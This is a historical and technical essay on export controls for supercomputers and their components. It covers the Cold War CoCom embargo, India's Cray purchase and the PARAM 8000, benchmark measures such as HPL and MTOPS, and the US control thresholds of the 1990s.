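# Export controls on supercomputers and their components

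## What computer export controls restrict and how a supercomputer is assembled

Export controls are laws that forbid sellers from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government's permission, called an export licence. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the use. Most controlled goods are weapons or "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Computers have been on dual-use lists since the Cold War because a machine fast enough to forecast the weather can also simulate a nuclear explosion.

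A supercomputer is a computer among the fastest of its day at numerical calculation. Export controls were simplest when each one was a single scarce product. Before the 1990s there were only a few in the world and American firms made almost all of them, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's report for the US Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). Today the fastest computers consist of tens of thousands of processors joined by a network. If one supplier refuses a buyer, the buyer can look for the parts elsewhere, design them domestically, or rent time on a machine in another country.

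### Why governments care

Nuclear weapons are the oldest worry, but supercomputers help more with refining them than with designing a first one. Physicists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and McLoughlin and Fergusson reported a common expert view that ordinary commercial computers were already enough to design one. A much faster machine helps a weapons laboratory make smaller and more efficient warheads with fewer test explosions, which also makes progress easier to hide. The simulations rely on computer codes and measurements that come partly from real tests, which few states have conducted. A supercomputer is therefore more useful to Russia or China, which have tested many weapons, than to a state starting from nothing. The United States uses its own machines in the same way. Its fastest, El Capitan, belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages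 the American warhead stockpile, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2025).

Code-breaking puts a different load on a computer because trying out possible keys splits into millions of independent jobs. A warehouse of unconnected machines can do it about as well as a supercomputer of the same total speed. Artificial intelligence is the newest reason for control. Developers train large AI models on thousands of accelerators (processors, such as GPUs, that do many simple calculations at once). In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to control the most advanced of these chips and the computers that contain them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

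### Who makes the rules

During the Cold War the Western allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), set up in Paris in 1949. Its members kept a common list of goods, met regularly to decide what could go to the Soviet bloc, and could block one another's exports. From 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, also had a separate agreement on sales to other countries. CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. McLoughlin and Fergusson took the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology after 1989 as proof of CoCom's effect. That is weak evidence on its own, since a planned economy might have fallen behind without any embargo.

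The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and is much looser. As McLoughlin and Fergusson described it, members agree on control lists, report their dual-use sales twice a year and tell each other within 60 days when they refuse a licence for a sensitive item. Members cannot veto each other's sales, and no rule stops one from selling what another has just refused.

So export controls now depend more on national law, above all on the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces American export rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, these also cover some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. BIS does not always write its own rules, however. BIS (2026) announced that its November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National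 Security Council.

### Item, buyer and use

The most familiar control applies to the item. BIS keeps a list of goods with technical limits, and anything above the limit needs a licence for certain destinations, whoever is buying. For whole computers, the measure was MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) until 2006 and then APP, a count of 64-bit arithmetic. Since 2023, the measure for single chips has been TPP, which also accounts for the length of the numbers. This method is easy to apply because an exporter can check a product's data sheet against the limit. However, the limit stays fixed while ordinary products get faster, and a buyer can order something just below it.

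A control can also apply to the buyer. BIS began the Entity List in February 1997 to name organisations that might divert American goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing now include any activity contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, according to BIS's *Entity List*. BIS says officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation is involved in such activity or is likely to be. Licence requirements differ between entries, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025), but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Broadened with New 50 Percent Rule* describes the general policy as a presumption of denial, so a seller should expect a refusal. The list's effectiveness depends on sellers knowing who is behind an order, and diversion, the movement of goods to a buyer the licence does not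 allow, often runs through a company that is not on any list.

An end-use control depends on what an item will be used for. The clearest example is section 744.23 of the American regulations, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Its February 2025 text requires a licence for a long list of chips, computers and components if the seller knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The list includes commercial processors far below any performance limit, so a processor that a Chinese office could buy without a licence needs one if the seller knows that a supercomputer centre will install it. The same applies to parts for repairing or maintaining the machine.

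BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic (10^17 operations a second), or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). That space would hold 400 cabinets of the size BIS gives as an example, standing side by side. Without a limit on space, the definition could cover all the computers in a city taken together.

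BIS normally refuses these applications too, but it judges a case on its merits when a foreign product outside the American rules performs the same function. This exception is based on the concept of foreign availability. If the buyer can get an equivalent from a supplier the control does not cover, a refusal deprives the American seller of a sale but does little to hinder the buyer. American computer companies made this argument to Congress for years.

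In November 2026 BIS extended its end-use controls beyond shipments of goods to cover remote access. It now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies remote access to more than a fixed amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### From processor to cluster

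A modern supercomputer is a cluster of many separate computers that a network joins into one machine. Each computer, called a server or node, contains memory and one or more processors. A processor holds many cores, the units that carry out instructions, on one chip or package. An accelerator holds thousands of simpler arithmetic units. Servers fill cabinets, and a network called the interconnect, which is much faster than an office network, links the cabinets. Software divides one large calculation among all the processors.

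A supercomputer can contain tens of thousands of processors. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen that TOP500 (2026) ranked the world's fastest in June 2026, has 13.79 million cores at 304 per processor, or about 45,360 processors.

The interconnect matters because most scientific problems do not split into independent jobs. A program that simulates an explosion divides space into blocks and assigns one to each server. After each small step of simulated time, servers with neighbouring blocks must exchange the pressures and temperatures at the blocks' edges before they can compute the next step. On a slow network, the processors spend much of their time waiting for this data. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a simple Ethernet network, where all messages share a single wire, strongly limits performance even on the fairly undemanding test used for the ranking.

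These layers can come from different companies and countries. JUPITER, in Germany, combines Nvidia's processors and network with cabinets from the European firm Eviden. El Capitan has processors from AMD and a network from HPE, the American manufacturer that also assembled it. The size of such a machine depends largely on how many units the owner buys. Lockwood, a specialist in high-performance computing, notes that the speed of a larger system can be predicted by multiplying the known speed of one combination of server and network. From published results, he estimated that Nvidia's H100, an accelerator in high demand for AI, runs at 36 to 43 teraflops (trillions of operations a second) on the standard test. At that speed, 23,000 to 28,000 H100s with a suitable network would make a machine of one exaflop, or 10^18 operations a second.

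### Peak speed, sustained speed and number formats

Manufacturers often quote peak performance, the calculated speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. An Intel Itanium 2 chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second could complete four operations per cycle, so its peak was six billion operations a second. The same calculation gives LineShine's published peak of 2.736 exaflops if each of its 13,789,440 cores, running at 1.55 billion cycles a second, completes 128 operations per cycle.

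Sustained performance is a computer's speed on a real program, so it varies with the program. It is usually measured with HPL, or High Performance Linpack, which solves a large system of *n* equations in *n* unknowns. This takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, and dividing that number by the time taken gives the speed. For example, 10,000 equations need about 670 billion operations, so a computer that finishes in 100 seconds has run at 6.7 billion operations a second. TOP500 has ranked machines by their best HPL result every June and November since 1993. HPL's arithmetic is very regular, which keeps processors busy and the results close to peak. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* concedes that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance.

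A companion test, HPCG, comes nearer to the irregular memory traffic of many simulations, and its results are sobering. LineShine reaches 80 per cent of its peak on HPL and 0.8 per cent on HPCG. Japan's Fugaku has only a quarter of El Capitan's HPL speed and almost matches it on HPCG, with 16.0 petaflops against 17.4. One can write the relation as

sustained speed = number of processors × peak speed of each × efficiency,

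where efficiency is the share of the peak that a given program can use. The processor's data sheet gives only the middle term.

A chip's speed also depends on the number format it uses. A computer stores each number in a fixed count of bits, and longer formats keep more digits: about 16 decimal digits in 64 bits, 7 in 32 bits and 3 in 16 bits. A physics simulation repeats its steps millions of times, and small rounding errors can accumulate until the result is useless, so weapons laboratories want 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500 also requires it. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that the US government had settled on 64-bit speed as the most meaningful measure for export control. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, tolerate less precise numbers, so developers train them largely in 16-bit or shorter formats,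 in which the same chip can do several times as many operations a second.

A third test, HPL-MxP, does most of its arithmetic in short number formats and then refines the answer. The table gives TOP500 results for the five exascale machines (those that reach one exaflop on HPL). Their processors and networks are as listed in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026).

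| Machine | Processors | Interconnect | HPL, exaflops | HPCG, petaflops | HPL-MxP, exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | LX2, Chinese design | LingQi | 2.198 | 22.00 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan (US) | AMD | HPE Slingshot | 1.809 | 17.41 | 16.7 |
| Frontier (US) | AMD | HPE Slingshot | 1.353 | 14.05 | 11.4 |
| Aurora (US) | Intel | HPE Slingshot | 1.012 | 5.61 | 11.6 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | Nvidia | Nvidia InfiniBand | 1.000 | none submitted | outside the top four |

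LineShine leads in 64-bit arithmetic, but it has less than half of El Capitan's speed in the mixed formats because it has no accelerators. Which machine is faster depends on whether regulators are worried about warheads or AI, and a rule that counts only one format will miss machines that are strong in the other.

The ranking is also incomplete because owners choose whether to submit their machines. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale-class systems but had stopped taking part. LineShine has since appeared on the list, but TOP500 (2026) reported no other big Chinese newcomer in November. Commercial AI data centres are mostly absent too. The 500 listed machines together reach 19.57 exaflops on HPL, equivalent to roughly half a million H100s by Lockwood's figures. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that more than 15 million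 H100-equivalents are installed for AI worldwide. The two totals measure different kinds of arithmetic, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough that the TOP500 list is a poor guide to who has computing power for AI.

### What a control can achieve

A licence refusal can deny a buyer a capability altogether, but partial success is more common. The buyer may get the capability years later, which matters because a three-year-old machine is already dated. The buyer may also have to spend more on middlemen, extra chips, a domestic industry or electricity. LineShine, for example, does 52 billion operations a second per watt on HPL, compared with 61 billion for El Capitan. Or the buyer may end up with a worse machine, one that has a respectable peak speed but runs the programs the buyer cares about slowly.

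Measuring any of these means comparing what the buyer got with what the buyer would have had on an open market, which nobody can observe. The best substitutes are what similar buyers elsewhere owned at the same date, what they paid, and how their machines performed on the same tests. Even then, a gap may have other causes, such as a small budget or a shortage of engineers. The underlying question is whether a government can in practice keep a given kind of computer from a determined buyer, and specialists call this controllability. A scarce machine from a single maker is highly controllable, while a processor that shops sell by the million is hardly controllable at all.

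Most present rules fall somewhere between the two and apply to the parts of a large machine. A ceiling on the speed of each chip limits one term of the relation above, but the buyer can still use more chips. Twice as many chips at half the speed give the same peak, at a higher price and usually with a larger electricity bill, and the network then has to supply twice as many chips with data. If efficiency falls only a little, the ceiling just makes the machine more expensive. If efficiency collapses, or if nobody outside the controls sells a good enough interconnect, limiting each part may limit the whole machine. The American rule on supercomputers tries to cover the whole machine directly, but it depends on sellers knowing where their parts will end up. The value of controlling components depends on how much a buyer loses by building from weaker or more numerous parts, and on whether that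 loss ever becomes large enough to stop a government that is willing to pay.

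## Refusing whole machines to the Soviet bloc and India

Until about 1990, a government that wanted one of the world's fastest computers had to buy it whole. Cray Research, the leading American maker, had only a little over 300 of its full-size machines in service by the early 1990s, according to *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994). If Washington refused a buyer, that buyer could smuggle a computer, copy an older design or develop its own, and the Soviet bloc did all three. India asked for a Cray in the 1980s and got a smaller one, but it also found another way, which was to buy ordinary chips and join them together.

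### Licences, vetoes and exceptions

CoCom originally had nothing to do with computers, as Leslie points out in *From CoCom to Dot-Com*. Its early lists even covered typewriters, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. By 1966 the British version of the list filled 15 pages of fine print and applied to thirteen communist countries. Agar's *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history based on British government files, traces how electronics came under it: transistors and then integrated circuits were listed, and as manufacturers built them into more products, those products needed permission too. The list also carried a warning to firms in bold type against passing on know-how, for instance to Soviet-bloc students training in British factories.

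Embargoed goods could still be sold to the Soviet bloc by exception. A Western European firm would argue, through its government, that the goods had no strategic importance, and the United States would usually try to block the sale, although American firms asked for more exceptions than anyone else. For computers, Britain and the United States roughly agreed that Britain could sell all but the most powerful machines, but not the technology for making them, and that the United States would let British manufacturers have the American components they needed. Cain, in *Computers and the Cold War*, describes this as a concession to keep Britain in CoCom. A presidential directive that the CIA later released similarly kept restraints on the means to design and produce computers and set permitted levels for finished systems.

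The Soviet Union planned to install 32,000 computers by the mid-1970s but could not make them all, nor could it make one suitable for Gosplan, its central planning agency. Britain had formed ICL in 1968 by merging nearly all its computer makers, and in the winter of 1969 ICL's chairman, John Wall, came back from Moscow hoping for orders of £50 million to £100 million from Eastern Europe over five years. He first needed CoCom's permission to export two computers, one of them for Gosplan. He urged ministers to hide the plan from IBM, which he expected to lobby Washington against it.

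In 1970 the United States vetoed the export of two more ICL computers, meant for a physics institute at Serpukhov, because they contained American components. The British prime minister, Edward Heath, appealed personally to President Nixon, who gave way after two months. In return, the United States wanted Britain to support tight controls on computers at the next review of the list. France, by contrast, let its national computer company go ahead with a project in Romania without CoCom's approval.

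American makers complained as well. The head of Control Data, a leading producer of supercomputers, told the Pentagon that its inconsistent handling of applications was turning the military and industry into adversaries, according to Phenomenal World (2021). One such dispute arose in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union wanted to buy Control Data's Cyber 76. Critics worried about what Soviet engineers would learn from the machine as well as what they would calculate on it. The Soviet Union was designing its own computer, the BESM-10, which was supposed to do 15 million operations a second but was late. One analyst told Time that its designers would surely get helpful ideas from having a Cyber 76 in the country.

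### Smuggled computers and copied ones

Soviet agencies also obtained computers illegally, usually by routing orders through a third country with a false statement of who would use the goods. According to Galeev and Sastry, the United States was the only one of CoCom's 17 members that controlled the re-export of its products, so a computer that had reached a friendly country could often be shipped onward. They say that a semiconductor-smuggling operation from 1977 to 1980 and a diversion of VAX computers in 1983 both helped Soviet missile and aerospace design.

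Penalties were mostly light. Lotysz's *Circumventing restrictions* describes a firm that prosecutors did not act against until they had 55 counts. Its president pleaded guilty, paid a $10,000 fine and lost his export rights for five years. In Britain, Agar found that many of the recorded export prosecutions in the 1950s involved gems and precious metals, and perhaps two involved strategic materials for the communist bloc. The main exception was the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair of the 1980s, in which a Japanese and a Norwegian company supplied the Soviet Union with computer controls for machine tools that made its submarines quieter. The United States banned imports of Toshiba products in response.

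The value of the smuggled computers to the Soviet economy is harder to judge. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic Committee had all pursued the same IBM computer. Ministries asked several intelligence services for identical machines at once. The VAX was also a minicomputer, much less powerful than a Cray. A stolen supercomputer would have been less useful than it seems because users depended on the maker for training, repairs and upgrades, often throughout the machine's life, as the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) explains.

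The Soviet Union could get more computers by copying Western ones. It had designed its own since the late 1940s, and its BESM-6 came close to the Western state of the art, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). The planners then decided to clone IBM's System/360, a family of computers introduced in 1964 and designed for mass production. They called the clones Ryad and hoped to have 35,000 of them running across the Warsaw Pact by 1980. Wall was trying to win this project for ICL when he went to Moscow.

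*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) treats the Soviet decision to use foreign computers as the turning point. In 1967 the Soviet leadership passed a resolution that made foreign computers part of its plan to expand production, and it moved money away from domestic research. This came within months of an American decision to allow licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. Cappiello infers from the timing that one led to the other, which is plausible but unproven. The consequences are better documented. Much original Soviet work stopped while engineers took Western models apart. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one."

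Work on a copy starts after the original is on sale, so the copy is late by at least the time it takes to make. It also needs chips about as good as the original's. In 1991 Soviet factories were still producing improved duplicates of the IBM 370 and two American minicomputer families, the PDP-11 and the VAX. By then, the National Academies' panel reported, Soviet officials admitted that their chip industry could no longer supply the parts to continue copying.

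Goodman and four colleagues reported that Russian factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western microprocessors had well over a million. Russia had not managed even a chip as dense as Intel's 386, which Intel had replaced in its own parallel computers by 1990. Two of the five worked at the University of Arizona and three were Russians, including Ivan Sofronov, head of computational mathematics at the nuclear weapons centre Arzamas-16.

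Soviet designers tried to make up for slow chips by using many of them. The PS-2100, which entered series production, dated from 1988 and had up to 640 processors and a rated speed of 1.5 billion 32-bit instructions a second. The MKP, a 1990 prototype, had one or two faster processors and a quoted speed of one gigaflops, or a billion floating-point operations a second. Cray's C-90, from about the same time, was rated at 16 gigaflops, and Intel offered versions of its Paragon rated from 5 to 300 gigaflops. These are all quoted speeds, and the Russian machines also had poor disks and very little remote access, so the gap in daily use was probably wider than the figures suggest.

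### Whether the embargo worked

Analysts still disagree about what CoCom achieved. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, argues that export controls played a critical role in the West's victory. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, writes that the embargo put the Soviets at a disadvantage while they bought and stole what they could. Leslie concludes that CoCom did not meaningfully hinder technology. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked, but they also describe its failures at length.

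British and American officials disagreed over whether raising Soviet costs was enough to justify the controls. Christopher Ewart-Biggs, a British diplomat in Paris, complained that "all we are doing in COCOM is making it marginally more expensive for them". The Americans saw the expense as a reason to continue. Soviet industry could not mass-produce reliable equipment, so it had to build powerful computers individually at great cost, and Western sales would have spared it that expense. British officials thought the American reasoning came dangerously close to economic warfare, but it seems a fair description of what the controls did.

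It is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag the controls caused. Goodman and colleagues named two main causes, a cumbersome political and economic system and a weak industrial base for chips. They attributed the country's isolation to both Western and Soviet policy, since Soviet rules also forbade designers to use Western components. Cappiello thinks that Western restrictions and the Soviet decision to copy Western machines reinforced each other, and that American officials sometimes failed to see how far the gap had widened. A free market in computers might have narrowed the gap, but the Soviet economy would not have made good use of everything it could buy. Arms plants and the Olympic Committee, for example, bid against each other for the same IBM machine.

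The effect on weapons is even less certain. Soviet mathematicians worked hard on algorithms that got more out of poor machines, and in the 1994 paper Russian specialists considered the results very successful for high-priority work. But they were judging their own community, and little of that work had appeared in the West. Still, a weapons centre had priority for the available computers, so the shortage may have hurt civilian users more than warhead designers.

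Exporters' losses are also hard to measure. In 1967 Britain's electronics trade body wanted CoCom's list scrapped, and its members suspected that American companies were keeping products on it until they were ready to sell to Eastern Europe themselves. The British electronics firm Ferranti warned in 1971 that it might stop making microelectronics and cut 1,500 jobs because the United States would not let it build a chip factory in Poland. Wall's figure of £50 million to £100 million was a salesman's hopeful forecast. All these figures come from companies that wanted the rules changed, and the Soviet bloc was so short of Western currency that nobody knows which orders would have followed.

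Refusing the Polish chip factory probably mattered more than refusing any computer. The National Academies' panel observed that computers usually have a useful life of five to eight years, while the equipment for making them stays useful much longer, and that denying this equipment limits a country's ability to build up its own production. CoCom could delay the arrival of a particular computer by a few years, but the lack of a good chip industry, which left the Soviet bloc with its worst shortage at the end, held back every Soviet computer.

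### India's Cray

India was a democracy outside both Cold War alliances, but it bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union and had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. In 1985 its prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told Ronald Reagan in New York that India needed a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Magzter retells the story from the memoir of Jagadish Shukla, an Indian-born climate scientist. Reagan agreed, and the National Security Council and other agencies then tried to talk him out of it.

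India had a good case for using a supercomputer to forecast the weather. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reports that a supercomputer could turn data from satellites and ground stations into a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150. At that speed, more than six of the ten days would have passed before the forecast was ready. But the same computer could help to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and some officials feared that the technology would leak from India to Moscow.

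India and the United States reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of deadlock. The United States had reportedly dropped its demand for American operators and surprise inspections, which India saw as an insult to its sovereignty. The model was still undecided. India wanted the latest machines from Cray or Control Data, and its official in charge of computer development said the country would not pull anything out of America's "garbage pit". India also showed interest in a Japanese computer. The small number of suppliers helped Washington, which had agreed with Japan in November on ground rules for competing over the sale, although American officials were soon complaining that the Japanese were breaking them.

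India had wanted the two-processor Cray X-MP/24, but the agreement it signed with the United States in October 1987 was for the one-processor X-MP/14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Cray had sold that model only to Western allies and to the Arabian-American Oil Company. A month later an Indian minister defended the purchase in a written answer to the upper house of parliament, printed as the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987). He said that the United States did not consider the X-MP/24 "releasable", that the two models had identical processors, and that the smaller one met India's needs. Since both models contained the same technology, refusing the larger one limited India's computing power but did nothing to keep Cray's design secret.

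Reports of the machine's price differ, with Shukla giving about $10 million, the Christian Science Monitor $15 million and the Los Angeles Times $20 million. It went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi and stayed under American security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). The terms excluded India's space and nuclear researchers. Only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site, so Washington seems to have recovered much of what it had conceded in 1986.

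Delays made a second Cray obsolete before delivery. In March 1993 the Washington Post reported that the $10 million supercomputer for India was sitting on the floor of Cray's factory in Wisconsin because of fears about nuclear weapons. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), a page on the history of Cray's machines, reproduces the report on the computer, whose serial number was SN1205.

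### The PARAM 8000

In 1987, tired of waiting for the Cray, India decided to build its own supercomputer. In August 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it 375 million rupees and three years to reach a peak speed of one gigaflops, or a billion floating-point operations a second. No mainframe or minicomputer then in India had a peak above 10 megaflops, a hundredth of that speed. *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, by L. M. Patnaik of the Indian Institute of Science, gives the fullest account.

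C-DAC bought transputers, small processors designed by the British company INMOS, instead of trying to build a fast processor, which would have required the kind of chip industry the Soviet Union lacked. Each transputer had built-in communication links, so that an engineer could wire it directly to others, and a program written for one could run on a network of them without changes. C-DAC designed the rest of the machine and wrote its software. It showed a 64-processor prototype in Zurich in 1990 and delivered the full 256-processor machine, the PARAM 8000, in August 1991. Patnaik says it was on time and within budget. Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer* confirms the date and the rating of one gigaflops.

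That rating is calculated in the usual way, by multiplying 256 processors by 4.25 megaflops each to get 1,088 megaflops. On real programs the machine reached 100 to 200 megaflops, about a tenth to a fifth of its peak. Patnaik nevertheless calls its scalability excellent in many applications, meaning that adding processors kept shortening the run time.

On paper, the PARAM 8000 was at least 50% faster than the X-MP/24, the Cray that Washington had refused. American agencies applied their supercomputer controls from 100 megaflops upwards, so the X-MP/14 presumably had a peak of at least that, and the X-MP/24, with twice the processors, at least 200. The X-MP/24 must have been slower than 666 megaflops, the combined peak of two processors from Cray's later Y-MP M-90.

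The PARAM's advantage shrank or disappeared in use, because it had to keep 256 slow processors busy while the Cray had only two fast ones. The PARAM's best sustained speed, 200 megaflops, would have matched the Cray only on programs that made the Cray run well below its peak. Some programs do, so the PARAM could have been faster on work that divided easily among its processors. Weather forecasting and explosion simulations do not divide easily.

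An attempt in about 1994 to move the weather centre's forecasting program from the Cray to a PARAM led to a public row, which Martin and Raghuram reported. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the transfer at C-DAC but by then worked for the company that sold Crays, said that the results were inexact, that adding processors did not increase the speed as much as it should have, and that performance was unstable. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, who had PARAMs to sell, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that the PARAM had still met the benchmarks.

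C-DAC had sold 30 machines by 1996, four of them abroad, which is respectable for a newcomer. But the weather centre reportedly planned to buy another Cray. So did the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, although it had built its own parallel computer after the United States denied it American machines. The head of its computer division said it would have to modify its parallel machines before they could do the fast jobs he had in mind. The PARAM was a supercomputer for users willing to rewrite their programs, but a poor replacement for a Cray for everyone else.

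The PARAM project's cost was modest, at 375 million rupees. Patnaik converts this to about $12 million, apparently at the exchange rate of the mid-1990s. At the 1988 rate of about 14 rupees to the dollar, it was nearer $27 million. Even so, India paid roughly the price of one or two Crays for a machine, a trained staff of 200 and a design it could build again. The PARAM arrived six years after Gandhi's request, and by then Cray's best machine had 16 times its peak speed.

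India's own supercomputer programme may also have loosened the controls. ThePrint reports two explanations for why Washington changed its mind about the X-MP, that the model was getting old and that Gandhi had set C-DAC to work on an Indian supercomputer. C-DAC did not exist until ten months after the two governments signed, so at most the plan for it could have influenced the decision in 1987. By 1996 Cray's representatives were advertising for Indian customers, and Bhatkar suspected that the Americans now wanted to stop an Indian industry from growing. A former C-DAC scientist feared that if India bought Crays and let its own programme decline, the Americans would refuse sales again.

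### What had kept whole machines controllable

Washington could monitor the Cray in New Delhi because it was what the National Academies' panel called a "high-walls" item. Makers build such products in tens or hundreds and give each a serial number. The machines are too large to move unnoticed, come from few suppliers, and keep internal records of who has used them. Their owners also depend on the manufacturer for maintenance, which a government can threaten to withdraw. According to the 1994 paper, Intel had shipped no more than 400 of its parallel supercomputers by then, and it was relatively easy to know where each one was.

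These features also allowed Washington to license a machine and still restrict its use. The main risk with a weather computer is "diversion in place", in which the owner uses it for weapons work without moving it. To guard against this, the United States required a Supercomputer Safeguard Plan for computers above a performance limit. The plan barred nationals of restricted countries from the computer room, allowed only approved programs, prohibited connections to outside networks and required staff to inspect the usage records daily. This was burdensome and sometimes humiliating for the buyer, but it gave the United States an alternative to refusing the sale.

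The PARAM removed most of these conditions. India built the machine itself, so no foreign company could refuse to sell it, count it or stop repairing it. The only imports were chips, the transputers made by INMOS. Goodman and colleagues counted more than a million transputers in existence and about 250,000 sales a year, through a distributor with offices in India and nearly two dozen firms that built them into larger systems. Tens or hundreds of the chips fitted in a suitcase, and an owner could throw away a faulty one and plug in another. Suppliers could not sell a harmless version, because the links that joined the chips into a large computer were part of each chip.

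Software remained a serious obstacle. Goodman and colleagues considered it the harder part of a system with hundreds or thousands of processors. Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the programs that managed its parallel machines, and Goodman and colleagues wrote that the hardware was "all but useless" without them. They therefore recommended that governments keep control of such software, especially its source code, the human-readable version that an engineer needs to adapt it. C-DAC overcame this obstacle by writing its own software. The PARAM 8000 and its successor required more than 300 person-years and over a million lines of code.

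This explains why the Soviet bloc did not do this first, despite having plenty of good programmers. Russian institutes built networks of small processors in the 1980s, but they used domestic parts and worked with real transputers only later. Vladimir Levin, one of the paper's authors, led an association of researchers who worked with transputers. India could legally buy a good commercial chip from the start, while Soviet designers had to use what their own factories produced.

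Goodman and colleagues concluded that governments should largely stop controlling any product that had sold 100,000 units, unless there were compelling reasons to continue. The National Academies' panel had suggested a stricter test, with cumulative production of a million units as one of its criteria. Researchers at Stanford University spent much of the 1990s studying where to draw the line, while the products kept advancing. IBM was already advertising that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray X-MP at Lawrence Livermore, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Washington and New Delhi had spent two years bargaining over the same Cray model.

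## The performance threshold of the 1990s

While there were only a few kinds of supercomputer, officials could control them by name. Under their 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. By the end of the decade there were more models, and workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, were approaching supercomputer speeds. In December 1988 the US Commerce Department proposed a general definition with a limit of 160 megaflops, the peak speed of the first Cray. In 1991 the United States and Japan gave up the list and agreed on security safeguards for any computer rated at 195 MTOPS or more, according to Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study. Over the next twelve years, American officials, manufacturers and members of Congress argued about how high the threshold should be.

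### How a computer got its rating

CoCom had adopted the new measure in June 1990. Its formal name was composite theoretical performance, and an engineer could work it out from a computer's specifications without running a program. For a single processor,

rating in MTOPS = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96),

where the word length is the number of bits in each number the processor handles. With 64-bit numbers the bracket equals 1, so 300 million operations a second count as 300 MTOPS. With 32-bit numbers it equals two-thirds, and the same speed counts as 200.

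Intel's Pentium II, a chip used in ordinary PCs in 1998, did floating-point arithmetic in 80-bit numbers and could complete one operation per clock cycle. At 350 million cycles a second, its rating was 350 × (1/3 + 80/96), or 408.33 MTOPS. The General Accounting Office's report *Export Controls* (1998) gives the same figure.

When processors shared one memory, the first counted in full towards a machine's rating and each of the others at 75 per cent, because processors that use the same memory slow one another down. A machine with six of these Pentium IIs would have been rated at about 1,940 MTOPS, and one with seven at about 2,250. When processors had separate memories, the discount also depended on the speed of the links between them.

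The rating still measured peak speed. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart pointed out that good software could make up for a difference of tens of per cent between two ratings, so a limit that fell between two similar machines did not separate a dangerous one from a harmless one. There was also no approved way to rate a group of separate computers connected by a network.

### From 195 to 190,000

In September 1993 the Clinton administration proposed raising the limit from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. The administration needed Japan's agreement, and the limit that took effect in February 1994 was only 1,500 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute the lower figure to Japan's protest against the unilateral American decision. Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998) attributes it to lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Both may have played a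 part.

In January 1996 the administration replaced the single limit with four tiers of countries. Exports to the first tier, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Exports to the second, which included Latin America, South Korea and much of Central Europe, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS. The third tier had 50 countries, among them Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, and its limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and weapons programmes and 7,000 for civilians. The fourth tier, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

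The administration also let exporters judge for themselves whether a Russian or Chinese customer was civilian. If it was, they could ship it a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, as long as they kept a record. Approved licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, while exports of fast computers rose from 301 to 3,330. Even under the old system, Commerce denied only one of 459 applications in 1995, though it might have refused some of the 63 that exporters withdrew.

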